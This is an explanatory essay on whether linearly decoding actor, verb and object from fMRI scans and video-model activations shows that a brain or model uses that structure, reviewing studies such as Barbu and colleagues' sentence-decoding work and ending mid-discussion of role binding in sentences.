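# Linear decoding of actor, verb and object in brains and video models, and whether it shows that the structure is used

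## What is decoded from an event, and what counts as using it

Linear decoding tests what information a brain or an artificial neural network carries about a stimulus. An experimenter records the activity that the stimulus evokes and trains a simple classifier to guess the stimulus from the recording. The method began in neuroscience in the early 2000s (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021, *Probing artificial neural networks*). Researchers began applying it to artificial networks around 2016, and in that field the classifier is usually called a probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at different points in the network, which measure it without disturbing it.

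Suppose someone watches a short video in which a man folds a chair on the right side of the picture. They can describe it in a sentence made of parts, or constituents: an actor, a verb, an object and a location. The activity in their brain may or may not have such parts. *The Compositional Nature of Event Representations in the Human Brain* (Barbu, Siddharth and colleagues, 2015), which reports brain scans of people watching videos of this kind, illustrates the difference with arithmetic. You can't recover 2 and 3 from their sum, 5, but the expression "2 + 3" still contains both. Similarly, the brain might have a single pattern for the man folding the chair that shares nothing with its pattern for the man folding a shirt. Or its pattern might have parts, with "fold" making a recognisable contribution whoever does the folding. A video model could work either way.

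If a classifier can separately identify the man, the folding and the chair from activity in a brain or a video model, we might conclude that the activity contains information about each part. Concluding that the brain or model uses that information is a further step, and most of the difficulty is in justifying it.

### Voxels and activations

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through the changes in blood oxygen that accompany it. In *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, Mahmoudi, Takerkart and colleagues (2012) point out that these changes mainly reflect the input to a population of neurons, not its output. Each image contains one signal value for each voxel, a small box of tissue. In *Classification of Self-Driven Mental Tasks from Whole-Brain Activity Patterns*, each voxel measured 3 by 3 by 4 millimetres, and the scanner took a snapshot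 of the brain every two seconds, with about 40,000 values in each snapshot.

Researchers can read a video model's internal numbers directly, without a scanner. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the hidden parts of a clip. The model cuts the clip into blocks two frames deep and 16 by 16 pixels across, and computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each block. *Sim-to-Real Traffic Scene Understanding by Decoupling Semantics from Caption Generation with V-JEPA* (2026) feeds eight frames of 384 by 384 pixels to a later version of the model. That makes 4 × 24 × 24 = 2,304 blocks with 1,024 numbers each, or nearly 2.4 million activations at the encoder's output alone.

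Experimenters often average over the blocks before training a probe, which here would leave 1,024 numbers. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) did this for most of their probes in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*. They also trained probes that keep the blocks separate, because averaging can obscure where in the picture and when in the clip something happened.

### A weighted sum and a threshold

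From here on it makes no difference whether the numbers came from a scanner or a network. The classifier takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the products and a constant:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

For example, a positive score could mean "fold" and a negative score "carry". Training sets the weights w and the constant b. For three or more verbs, a common approach is to train one classifier for each verb against all the others.

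Two voxels are enough to show how this works. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, draw a case in which one voxel carries information about the stimulus and the other carries none, while the noise in the two is correlated. Here is a version with invented numbers, where the noise is identical in both voxels:

| Video | Voxel 1 (x₁) | Voxel 2 (x₂) | Score = x₁ − x₂ − 2 |
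|---|---|---|---|
| fold | 4 | 1 | +1 |
| fold | 5 | 2 | +1 |
| fold | 6 | 3 | +1 |
| carry | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| carry | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| carry | 4 | 3 | −1 |

Voxel 1 is usually higher for folding, but a reading of 4 occurs with both verbs, so no threshold on voxel 1 alone sorts all six scans. Voxel 2 takes the same three values for both verbs, so it cannot distinguish them by itself. With the weights w = (1, −1) and b = −2, the classifier gets every scan right, because subtracting voxel 2 cancels the noise. Voxel 2 therefore gets a weight as large in magnitude as voxel 1's even though it carries no information about the verb on its own, so the weights do not show where the brain represents verbs.

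A classifier with 40,000 weights and a few hundred training scans can usually sort those scans perfectly even if they contain only noise, so it has to be judged on test data that played no part in the training. For example, a new scan of folding that reads (5.5, 3.1) scores 0.4, which is correct, while another that reads (4.6, 2.9) scores −0.3 and is misclassified as "carry". Since scans are expensive, experimenters use each one for both training and testing through cross-validation. They might split the data into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, repeat this until every part has been used as the test, and average the results. The parts have to be independent for this to work. *Action Intentions, Predictive Processing, and Mind Reading* warns that slow drift in the fMRI signal can make trials of the same task resemble each other over time, which probably inflates the accuracy.

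The test data also determine what a classifier's success shows. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the example of a classifier that tells one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog. It should succeed on new recordings of responses to those two photographs almost anywhere in the visual system, including the retina, because different images evoke different patterns. Testing whether the patterns distinguish cats from dogs in general requires photographs of other cats and dogs. Likewise, a classifier for "fold" needs to be tested on videos not used in training, preferably of other people folding other things.

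An accuracy has to be compared with the chance level, the score that guessing would achieve. With n equally frequent answers, chance is 1/n. Barbu and colleagues used four actors, three verbs, three objects and two directions or locations, so chance was 25 per cent for the actor, 33 for the verb, 33 for the object and 50 for the location. For a whole sentence it was one in 72, or 1.39 per cent. An accuracy of 45 per cent would therefore be well above chance for the actor but below chance for the location. Chance can differ from 1/n when some answers are more frequent than others. If two thirds of the videos showed folding, a classifier that always answered "fold" would be right 67 per cent of the time. *Hearing faces and seeing voices* describes one way to account for this, which is to shuffle the labels of the training data, train the classifier on them and measure its accuracy.

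A feature is linearly decodable if a linear classifier recovers it above chance from data outside its training set. With enough trials, even 30 per cent accuracy meets this standard when chance is 25 per cent.

### Four claims behind one score

Researchers train probes to find out what a model understands or relies on, and they offer the scores as evidence. Assran and colleagues list V-JEPA 2's probe results under the heading "Understanding", though their probe is a small attention network, not a linear classifier. Joseph and colleagues use linear probes, along with experiments that suppress parts of the network, to investigate whether video models need to "rely on factorized representations" of physical variables. In brain research, people infer representation from decoding often enough that Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) named the inference the decoder's dictum in *Decoding the Brain*,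 where they reject it.

Four claims tend to be conflated here: that the activity contains information about the event, that this information is linearly decodable, that it is bound to roles, and that the system uses it. Each of the first three can be true while the next is false.

Information about a feature is present if the activity depends statistically on that feature, however complicated the dependence. By that standard, information about the chair is present in the retina, because everything the viewer learns about the chair from the video passes through it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between present and readable information by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains at least as much information as the photograph, but a person reading it would not recognize the lion.

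A linear classifier can fail to decode a verb even when the activations fully determine it. The smallest example has two activations, each either 0 or 1. The video shows folding when exactly one of them is 1, and carrying when both are 0 or both are 1. A linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b would need w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 for the folding videos, and b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 for the carrying videos. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, so no weights and bias can satisfy all four.

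Something similar happens in real models. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, trained probes to judge whether the events in a video were physically plausible. They tested the probes on pairs of nearly identical videos, one plausible and one implausible, and counted a pair as correct only if the probe judged both videos correctly. On averaged activations from the first V-JEPA model, each at its best layer, a linear probe got 47.5 per cent of the pairs right and a small nonlinear network got 87.7 per cent. Much of the information was therefore present in the activations, but in a form that a weighted sum could not extract.

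Binding ties each participant in an event to its role, chiefly that of agent (the one who acts) or patient (the one acted on). It distinguishes "dog chases man" from "man chases dog". Imagine a layer with one activation for "dog", one for "man" and one for "chase". Videos of these two events would both produce (1, 1, 1). Three linear classifiers could identify the dog, the man and the chasing without error, but no decoder, linear or not, could recover from this layer who was chasing whom. This problem is easy to miss in the folding video, because anyone who has the three words can tell from general knowledge that the chair is what gets folded.

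Suppose the layer has four more activations, for dog as chaser, dog as chased, man as chaser and man as chased. The two videos give (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), so a linear probe can read off the roles perfectly. But suppose also that every connection from these four activations to later layers has a weight of zero, and that the model correctly answers "who is chasing?" by a separate route, based on which figure is behind the other. The four activations then have no effect on the model's answer, even though the probe decodes the roles from them. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) accepts that a state can hold relevant information in an easily decodable format and still go unused, and it classes linear decodability as evidence of a *usable* format. This is reasonable, because a neuron can compute something like a weighted sum of its inputs, so a neuron connected to enough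 of the pattern could read out whatever a linear classifier can. It doesn't show that any neuron does so, though early probing work on language models largely assumed this, according to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021).

A feature can also be used without being linearly decodable, so a failed linear probe doesn't prove that the feature is unused. For example, a later layer could recover the verb from the two-activation code above with a nonlinear function, and the model could then answer every question about folding correctly, even though every linear probe of that code would fail.

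### What it takes to use a feature

A system uses a feature if changing only that feature inside the system changes its behaviour in the way we would expect from what the feature represents. For example, suppose a model answers questions about the video of a man folding a chair. We change "fold" to "carry" in its activations, leave the man, the chair and the location unchanged, and ask what happened. If the model now answers that the man carried the chair, it uses the feature. If it produces gibberish or names a different man, the change had an effect, but not the one we would expect from replacing "fold" with "carry".

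Without those conditions the test is too easy to pass. Cutting the optic nerve stops a person from naming the chair, but this shows only that seeing requires an optic nerve. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) cites a much better case, a 1990 experiment in which Salzman, Britten and Newsome electrically stimulated neurons in a monkey's middle temporal area, a region that responds to visual motion. Stimulating neurons that prefer a given direction of motion biased the monkey's reports towards that direction.

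Showing that a feature is used requires changing it, because a feature can predict the answers without affecting them. Suppose one activation determines a model's answer, and an exact copy of it feeds into nothing. The copy predicts every answer, including the mistakes, so recordings cannot show that it is unused. Changing only the copy would show this, because the answers would stay the same. Pohl and colleagues, who write that "Use implies causality," describe the equivalent in a brain: an area into which activity merely spills over from the area that matters. They grant that predicting errors has some value, since it makes it less likely that the activity and the answer both just follow the stimulus. But recordings cannot rule out that some other, unobserved response drives the behaviour.

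Use is also relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Harding's "Use Criterion", which requires a system to use the information to perform a particular task. The paper objects that building the task into the notion of representation makes that notion less general. But use itself seems unavoidably relative to a task, since a model might draw on "fold" when it writes a caption and ignore it when it predicts the next frame. Baker and colleagues add a harder case, in which a person holds something in working memory and never has occasion to act on it. One part of the brain may be using information that another part supplies, but behaviour will not show this unless the experimenter finds a task that requires the memory.

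An experimenter who tries to change "carry" into "fold" by pushing the activity along the probe's weights may be pushing in the wrong direction. In the two-voxel example, this push raises voxel 1 and lowers voxel 2, whereas the brain's actual response to folding raises voxel 1 and leaves voxel 2 unchanged. The weights that decode the verb best therefore differ in direction from the change in activity that the verb produces. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a toy transformer (a small version of the network type behind most current models), where probes fitted by ordinary least squares decoded their target but interventions along them failed. When such a push has no effect, the network may not use the verb, or the direction of the push may be wrong.

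## Decoding actor, verb and object while people watch videos

The video of a man folding a chair comes from an experiment in which Barbu and colleagues tried to decode a whole sentence from a single brain scan. They succeeded far more often than chance, and concluded that the brain represents events compositionally, with separate patterns for the verb and the object that do not change each other much. Their data support part of that conclusion, but separate classifiers can decode the verb and the object even from a brain that does not keep them separate. Barbu and colleagues did not run the test needed to rule this out, but other groups have run versions of it.

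### Seventy-two sentences

In the clips, each of four actors carries, folds and leaves a chair, a shirt and a tortilla against a plain background, with only a table also in view. Barbu and colleagues mirrored the footage so that carrying and leaving go leftward or rightward, and folding happens on the left or right. There are three to seven clips of each of the 72 combinations of actor, verb, object, and direction or side.

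Eight people watched the clips in the scanner, but one moved too much, so the analysis covers seven. Each person completed eight runs, and each run presented all 72 combinations once, for a total of 576 presentations. Every verb therefore occurred equally often with every object and every actor. This counterbalancing prevents a classifier from using the shirt, for example, as a clue that someone is folding. An earlier paper, *The Compositional Nature of Verb and Argument Representations in the Human Brain* (Barbu, Siddharth and colleagues, 2013), decoded the verb for three viewers with 79 to 87 per cent accuracy, against a chance level of 17 per cent. But its clips of six verbs came from an existing video collection, and in such clips a classifier can exploit whatever object or scenery tends to accompany a verb.

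Barbu and colleagues classified one brain snapshot per two-second clip, the third after the clip began, because the blood-oxygen signal peaks five or six seconds after the event that causes it. Each snapshot had 143,360 voxels. They ranked the voxels by how much their average values differed between categories, relative to the variation within each category, and kept the top 4,000. A second selection step reduced these to about 1,100. They then trained a linear support vector machine, which separates categories with the widest possible gap. For cross-validation, they trained on seven runs and tested on the eighth, selecting voxels from the training runs only.

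| | Chance (%) | Trained on the same person (%) | Trained on the other six (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 25.0 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| Verb | 33.3 | 78.9 | 48.0 |
| Object | 33.3 | 59.8 | 42.0 |
| Direction | 50.0 | 84.6 | 65.5 |
| Location | 50.0 | 71.3 | 60.6 |
| Whole sentence | 1.4 | 13.8 | 4.4 |

All of these averages are significantly above chance. The last column suggests that the informative patterns are in roughly similar places in different people's brains, although accuracy drops considerably when the classifier is trained only on other people's data.

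Separate classifiers decoded the parts of each sentence, because a classifier for whole sentences would have had only seven training examples of each. A sentence counted as correct when all of its parts were decoded correctly, which happened about one time in seven. This is ten times chance, but the actor classifier contributed little to it. If the actor classifier had guessed at random, the sentence score would still have been about 0.25 × 0.789 × 0.598 × 0.80 = 9.4 per cent, where 0.80 is the average accuracy for direction and location.

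Much of the verb classifier's success could come from visual motion, which the brain registers long before it has anything like a concept of folding. People who carry or leave something move across the picture, while people who fold something stay in place. A classifier that detected only this difference would label every folding clip correctly and choose at random between the other two verbs, for an accuracy of 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 67 per cent. The actual accuracy was 79 per cent, so the classifier could also distinguish carrying from leaving to some extent.

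Another weakness is that although the test scans were new, most of the clips probably were not. For each presentation, Barbu and colleagues picked at random from the three to seven clips of that combination. If the draws were independent, a test clip had a 66 to 94 per cent chance of having appeared in the seven training runs. The accuracies are therefore weaker evidence about folding in general than they would be with new clips.

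### Joint and separate classifiers

Barbu and colleagues also trained joint classifiers, which learn combinations such as fold–shirt as single categories. If the brain's pattern for folding depended heavily on the object, a joint classifier should do better than separate ones, because it can learn the pattern for each pair. The joint verb–object classifier did only slightly better. It was right 49.6 per cent of the time, while the separate classifiers were both right 47.9 per cent of the time.

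Multiplication gives a rough check on the second number, 47.9 per cent. If the verb and object classifiers made mistakes independently, both would be right in 0.789 × 0.598 = 47.2 per cent of cases. That is very close to 47.9, so when one classifier got a scan wrong, the other was hardly more likely than usual to get it wrong too. In 2013, Barbu and colleagues had used the same multiplication to estimate how often separate classifiers would all be right, with two viewers. The estimate was 52.9 per cent for the first viewer, against 55.4 for the joint classifier, and 39.7 against 41.0 for the second.

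The near-tie is less informative than it looks, because the joint classifier had fewer examples of each class to learn from. The seven training runs contained 168 examples of each verb but only 56 of each verb–object pair. With unlimited data, a joint classifier should never do much worse than separate ones, because it could match their answers by adding the verb score to the object score for each pair. But in Barbu and colleagues' results it often does worse. For object and direction together, the joint classifier reached 39.1 per cent and the separate ones 46.2. For actor, object and direction, where it had just 14 examples of each combination, it reached 8.7 per cent and the separate ones 16.3. The most likely reason is a shortage of examples, which could also be hiding a real advantage for the joint classifier on verb–object pairs.

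The other two arguments concern where in the brain the information is. In a searchlight analysis, Barbu and colleagues moved a small sphere across the brain, trained a classifier on the voxels inside it at each position, and mapped where accuracy was highest. They compared the maps for separate classifiers, such as those for verb and object. On average, only 3.7 per cent of the voxels that appeared in any of the maps being compared appeared in all of them. Together, the separate maps contained 61 per cent of the voxels in the map for the corresponding joint classifier. They took this as a sign that a joint classifier mostly combines information from separate regions. Maps of the classifiers' weights gave similar figures, 2.1 and 51 per cent, but weights are a poor guide to where a signal is, as the two-voxel example showed.

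### Decoding a verb that has no pattern of its own

Barbu and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion from the verb score alone. They write that if the brain encoded folding differently for each object, "it would not be possible to decode this verb with performance above chance", because the design is counterbalanced. They had already said much the same about carrying in 2013. A small invented example shows why this plausible reasoning is mistaken.

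Imagine a brain with nine voxels, one for each pair of verb and object. The fold–chair voxel reads 1 when someone folds a chair and 0 the rest of the time, and the other eight work the same way. This is a conjunctive code, in which each combination has a pattern of its own and shares no part of it with any other. Nothing in this brain responds to folding as such. A linear classifier can nevertheless detect folding by adding up three voxels:

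fold score = x(fold, chair) + x(fold, shirt) + x(fold, tortilla)

The sum is 1 for every folding video and 0 for every other video. With similar sums for carrying and leaving, the classifier identifies the verb correctly every time. Counterbalancing prevents it from inferring the verb from the object, but it can still learn three unrelated patterns and label all three "fold".

This trick works only for pairs that occurred in training. Suppose the experimenter withholds three of them, one for each verb and each object:

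| | chair | shirt | tortilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| fold | train | **test** | train |
| carry | **test** | train | train |
| leave | train | train | **test** |

The fold–shirt voxel is now 0 throughout training, so the support vector machine gives it a weight of zero. When the classifier is tested on a video of someone folding a shirt, only that voxel is active, so the three verbs get equal scores and the classifier has to guess. Its accuracy on the held-out combinations is one in three, which is chance.

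A second brain has six voxels, three for the verbs and three for the objects. During training, its "fold" voxel is 1 for the chair and the tortilla, so the classifier gives it a positive weight. The voxel is also 1 for the shirt. Trained in the same way as before, the classifier classifies all three held-out pairs correctly. Both brains therefore give scores of 100 per cent when training includes all nine pairs, and their scores differ only on combinations left out of training.

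In Barbu and colleagues' analysis, every combination occurred exactly seven times in the training data, so above-chance verb decoding cannot rule out a conjunctive code. Training on other people's scans doesn't help, because those included every combination too. The analysis could have left some verb-object pairs out of training and tested on them without any more scanning, because the videos already cross every verb with every object.

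The comparison with joint classifiers does provide some evidence here, because real voxels are noisy. In the nine-voxel brain, the fold score adds up three voxels, of which at most one carries signal on a given scan. If the noise in the voxels is independent and equally strong, the sum is √3 (about 1.7) times as noisy as a single voxel. Two separate classifiers should then do noticeably worse than a well-trained joint classifier, which can use each voxel separately. The two separate classifiers should also tend to fail on the same scans, since they depend on the same voxels. Barbu and colleagues found neither effect, which makes a purely conjunctive code unlikely, even allowing for the shortage of training examples.

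The separate regions strengthen the case. Every voxel in the nine-voxel brain carries information about both the verb and the object, so its two searchlight maps should coincide. In the real data, the verb and object maps shared only 15 per cent of their combined voxels, although this was the largest overlap between any two maps in the study. It was also more than chance would produce, since each map kept fewer than 10 per cent of the positions, and two maps of that size placed at random would share at most about 0.01/0.19 = 5 per cent. A map of the best positions also leaves out places where the information is present but weaker.

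The data do not rule out a mixture. The brain might have a pattern for folding that is common to all objects, plus an adjustment for each object. Or some regions might keep the parts separate while others merge them, a possibility that Barbu and colleagues allow. About a fifth of the joint verb–object map lay outside both the verb map and the object map, and three quarters of the joint actor–verb–object map lay outside the separate maps for its parts.

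Baldassano, Beck and Fei-Fei (2016), in *Human–Object Interactions Are More than the Sum of Their Parts*, looked for such merging directly, using still pictures. In one experiment, 12 people saw images of someone pushing a shopping cart, pulling luggage, using a computer or using a typewriter. They also saw the person and the object separately, each cut out of the full image so that the person's pose was unchanged. The researchers trained a classifier on responses to the full images, then tested it on the average of the responses to the person alone and the object alone. If a region simply adds up the parts, the classifier should still work on these averages.

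In some brain regions, the response to a person interacting with an object was close to a simple combination of the responses to the person and the object. One was the rear part of the parahippocampal place area, which is active when people look at scenes. In the posterior superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, the responses to the person and the object did not predict the response to the interaction. Baldassano and colleagues conclude that this region encodes the interaction as something more than its components. The study used photographs, not videos, but the difference between regions makes it hard to generalize about the whole brain.

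### New objects and new actors

Cross-decoding means training a classifier on one set of conditions and testing it on another. *Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex links abstract planning to motor execution*, a study of how people plan sequences of actions, defines "abstraction" as a decoder's performance on conditions it was not trained on. Several groups have used cross-decoding with videos of actions.

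Moritz Wurm and Angelika Lingnau ran a test very similar to the one missing from Barbu and colleagues' analysis. *The neural bases of different levels of action understanding* (Marneweck and Vallence, 2015) describes and criticizes it. Viewers watched someone open or close a water bottle with a screw cap, a wine bottle with a cork, and a box with a lid. Wurm and Lingnau trained a classifier to tell opening from closing using only the water bottle, then tested it on all three objects. The classifier succeeded on the water bottle in three areas: the ventral premotor cortex (which helps to control movement), the inferior parietal lobule, and the lateral occipitotemporal cortex (towards the back and side of the brain). It succeeded on the wine bottle and the box only in the last two areas.

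A conjunctive code would produce the premotor result, in which a classifier can read "open" from the activity only if the object stays the same. A weak signal could also explain why the classifier fails on a new object, since such transfer is usually harder. In the other two areas, opening a bottle and opening a box must share some pattern of activity, which they do not in the nine-voxel brain.

However, they may share something other than the idea of opening. Marneweck and Vallence point out that opening and closing still differed in how they looked and in the path the hand took. The occipitotemporal cortex is important for perceiving visual form, so its activity may reflect those differences rather than the goal of the action. Testing on a held-out object rules out a code specific to each object, but not a visual cue that all the objects share. Likewise, a classifier for the carry, fold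 and leave videos would easily pass the held-out test if it relied on whether the actor crosses the picture.

Changing the actor is another way to remove such cues. Karakose-Akbiyik, Caramazza and Wurm (2023), in *A shared neural code for the physics of actions and object events*, replaced the human actor with a ball. Their 25 participants watched videos of people kicking, jumping over or walking in front of something, and of balls hitting, bouncing over or rolling in front of something. In all the brain regions the team examined, a classifier trained on the videos of people could sort the ball videos into the three types of event, and vice versa. Classification even worked when the training videos showed balls and inanimate objects and the test videos showed only people, such as a woman jumping over a boy.

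A person jumping and a ball bouncing don't look much alike, but they follow a similar path. The classifier also succeeded in early visual areas, which respond to simple features such as position and movement. Karakose-Akbiyik and colleagues acknowledge that some of these features differed between the three types of event. For example, kicks and hits took place in one half of the picture, while the other events spanned all of it. They doubt that these differences fully explain the classifier's success, because accuracy was higher in most of the regions associated with observing actions than in early visual areas. Their argument is reasonable, but a region can also have higher accuracy because its signal is cleaner.

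### Changing the format

Barbu and colleagues' classifier may have decoded words that participants were silently saying, rather than parts of the event as they saw it, and testing with new objects or new actors would not rule this out. Participants had seen sample clips, knew which actors, verbs and objects to expect, and were told to think of the matching sentence after each clip. Someone who silently says "Dan carried the tortilla leftward" is producing separate words, whether or not their visual system divides the event into parts. Barbu and colleagues concede that the instruction may have made the parts separable. Participants also did not have to speak or press a button, so there was no behaviour to compare with the classifier's output.

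Wurm and Caramazza (2019), in *Distinct roles of temporal and frontoparietal cortex in representing actions*, gave no such instructions and used sentences as a separate test. Their analysis covers 21 people who did not know the study's purpose or design. In one session, participants watched videos of eight hand actions (giving, taking, opening, closing, stroking, scratching, gesturing agreement and gesturing disagreement), and in the other they read sentences describing the same actions. Their only task was to press a button when an action was incomplete or meaningless, or when a sentence was ungrammatical or made no sense. Each action had 24 videos, which varied in actor, setting, camera angle and objects, and 24 sentences, which varied in wording and font.

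A classifier trained on the videos and tested on the sentences, or the other way round, succeeded in only one area of the left posterior temporal cortex. Its accuracy there peaked at 17.7 per cent, against a chance level of 12.5. When Wurm and Caramazza trained and tested on videos alone, accuracy nearby reached 35.5 per cent, so only a small part of the pattern is shared between videos and sentences.

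In frontal and parietal areas, Wurm and Caramazza's classifiers could identify the actions from either videos or sentences, but a classifier trained on one failed on the other. In the regions they examined, the data were roughly five to nine times as probable if there was no transfer as if there was some, which is evidence against transfer. So a brain area can carry decodable information about the same action in two formats without using the same pattern for both, and overlap between the maps for videos and sentences is not enough to show a shared code.

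Viewers might still have put the videos into words without being told to. Wurm and Caramazza reasoned that people who had read the sentences first would be more likely to do this, but the order of the sessions made no difference to the result. Decoding accuracy also did not depend significantly on how much people said they had verbalised, though Wurm and Caramazza acknowledge that people may verbalise too automatically to notice.

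A score of 17.7 per cent also doesn't show how specific the shared pattern is. The eight actions form four pairs of related actions, such as giving and taking. A classifier that could identify the pair but not the action within it would score 50 per cent, and one that could tell only whether an action was directed at another person would score 25 per cent, so the shared pattern could be quite coarse. Wurm and Caramazza considered whether the classifier was detecting what the action was directed at rather than the action itself. They argued against this because the area hardly overlaps with those known to respond to objects, hands and bodies. Its location makes the explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

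Karakose-Akbiyik and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could transfer between videos and sentences, but they switched between people and balls as well. For instance, a classifier trained on a video of a boy jumping over a box had to recognize the event in the sentence "The ball bounces over the box". It succeeded in the left occipitotemporal cortex and two neighbouring regions, including the inferior parietal lobe, where Wurm and Caramazza had found no transfer. Karakose-Akbiyik and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because they used whole-body movements along a path, while Wurm and Caramazza used hand actions.

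Sentences remove nearly all the visual detail. To find out which details matter, researchers have also used formats that remove only some of it, such as photographs, which remove the motion. Penn Today describes a study by Hafri, Trueswell and Epstein that looked for brain areas with a consistent code for an action across different visual inputs, and Wurm and Caramazza cite evidence that posterior temporal cortex responds similarly to photographs and videos of an action. In *Decoding the physics of observed actions in the human brain* (2025), 24 participants saw five actions, including breaking a stick and squashing a plastic bottle. Each action appeared as an ordinary video, a pantomime without the object, a moving stick figure, and an animation in which a circle with a smiling face acted on a simple shape. In the animation of breaking a stick, the shape divided in two.

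The stick figures show the body movements without the object, and the animations show the effect on the object without the body. Classifiers trained on the ordinary videos transferred better to the animations in the anterior inferior parietal lobe and better to the stick figures in the superior parietal lobe. The study infers that the first area is more sensitive to what an action does to its object, and the second to how the body moves. If so, a verb classifier uses different information depending on the brain region. It could identify "break" from activity related to the object's change of shape in one region and to the arm movements in another.

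In the same study, changing the format did not remove every visual cue. The brain classifier also transferred weakly from videos to animations in the early visual cortex, where responses to a stick and a geometric shape should have little in common. A classifier trained only on the clips' motion energy, a measure of how much movement there is in each direction, identified the actions across formats 30 per cent of the time, against a chance level of 20 per cent. So the animations, though made as abstract as possible, still shared some motion with the actions they represented. A further analysis found that motion energy did not account for the patterns in the parietal and occipitotemporal areas. Those patterns reflected the broad type of effect, such as a change of shape or location, rather than the specific action.

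Together, these experiments are better evidence than Barbu and colleagues' analyses that some brain areas have a pattern for an action that stays partly the same across objects, actors and formats. They provide much less evidence about the object. Each of Barbu and colleagues' clips showed only one of the three objects, so the object classifier only had to detect which one was present. If a shirt were lying on the table while the man folded the chair, the classifier might well output "shirt". Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that a compositional code would have to specify which of the two he is folding, and that their findings do not address this.

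## From the parts of an event to who did what to whom

A test of binding needs events whose participants can swap roles, such as a dog biting a man and a man biting a dog. Barbu and colleagues' videos showed no such events, but several other fMRI studies have looked for signs of binding, mostly in people reading sentences. There is reasonable evidence that some brain regions distinguish who did what to whom, but the effects are small, and the form the information takes is much less clear.

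### Adding up the participants

In a plain additive code, the pattern for an event is the sum of the patterns for its parts. The two biting events have the same parts, so their sums are the same and the code cannot distinguish them. The "dog", "man" and "chase" activations could not show who was chasing whom for the same reason. Richer patterns would not help, even if the man and the dog each had a pattern over a million voxels.

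Giving each participant a different pattern for each role solves the problem, and one way to do this is with slots. Let (1, 0) stand for a man and (0, 1) for a dog, and leave out the verb, which is the same in both events. Take four numbers, and let the first two be a slot for the agent and the last two a slot for the patient:

dog bites man = (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

man bites dog = (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1)

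The brain is still only adding, but "dog as agent" and "dog as patient" are now different patterns.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described a general method for building such codes, the tensor product. Each participant has a vector f and each role has a vector r. Multiplying every number in f by every number in r gives a grid, written f ⊗ r, with the product fᵢrⱼ in row i and column j. The whole event is the sum of the grids:

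dog bites man = (dog ⊗ agent) + (man ⊗ patient)

With agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1), the two columns of the grid are the two slots above. But other role vectors work too, as long as neither is a multiple of the other. With agent = (1, 1) and patient = (1, −1), the grids are:

| | dog bites man | man bites dog |
|---|---|---|
| man row | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| dog row | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The roles can be recovered from these grids even though no single number belongs to the agent or the patient alone. To find the agent, each row is multiplied by the agent vector entry by entry, and the products are added and divided by two. For "dog bites man", the man row gives (1 − 1)/2 = 0 and the dog row gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, so the result is (0, 1), the vector for dog. *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles* (Lalisse and Smolensky, 2021) calls the version with separate slots localist and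 the version with shared units distributed. A scanner could find one area for agents and another for patients only if the brain used the localist version.

A much cruder code can look like binding. Suppose the brain adds the participants' patterns but responds twice as strongly to the agent, perhaps because agents attract attention. If the man's number comes first, "dog bites man" is (1, 2) and "man bites dog" is (2, 1). The role vectors are then just 1 and 2, which breaks the rule that neither can be a multiple of the other. A classifier can still tell the two events apart, but only by which participant is more prominent. If a bright red coat drew attention to the patient, the classifier would mislabel the patient as the agent. With three or more possible participants, a linear classifier could always identify the agent by choosing the largest number, but it could not always identify the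 patient, whose 1 lies between the agent's 2 and the 0 of anyone absent.

Experimenters therefore have to separate roles from whatever usually accompanies them. In sentences, the main suspect is word order.

### Mirror-image sentences

Frankland and Greene (2015) used the passive voice to control for word order in *An architecture for encoding sentence meaning in left mid-superior temporal cortex*. In their first experiment, people read mirror-image sentences such as "the grandfather kicked the baby" and "the baby kicked the grandfather", in active and passive voice. A classifier using activity from the left mid-superior temporal cortex, a strip along the upper part of the temporal lobe, told the two meanings apart regardless of voice with about 57 per cent accuracy, against a chance level of 50. Readers almost never confuse such sentences, so if the brain keeps this information in that region,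 the scanner picks up very little of it.

Mixing active and passive sentences makes word order a poor clue to the agent. The grandfather is the agent if the sentence is active and begins with him, or if it is passive and begins with the baby. A classifier given only the first noun therefore does no better than chance. Adding the voice as a separate signal would not help a linear classifier, because no weighted sum of the two signals can sort cases by that rule, as with the two-activation code for folding and carrying. Successful decoding could still come from a brain with an unrelated pattern for each of the four sentences, if the classifier was trained on all four.

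Emotional impact is another possible clue, because a grandfather kicking a baby is more disturbing than a baby kicking a grandfather. Frankland and Greene used this difference and found that activity patterns in the temporal region predicted how strongly the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, responded to the sentence. A second region, near the right insula, distinguished the mirror-image sentences about as well but did not predict the amygdala's response. They took the temporal region's link to the amygdala as a sign that the amygdala uses information from that region. That is plausible, but a disturbing sentence might also change the temporal response by holding the reader's attention.

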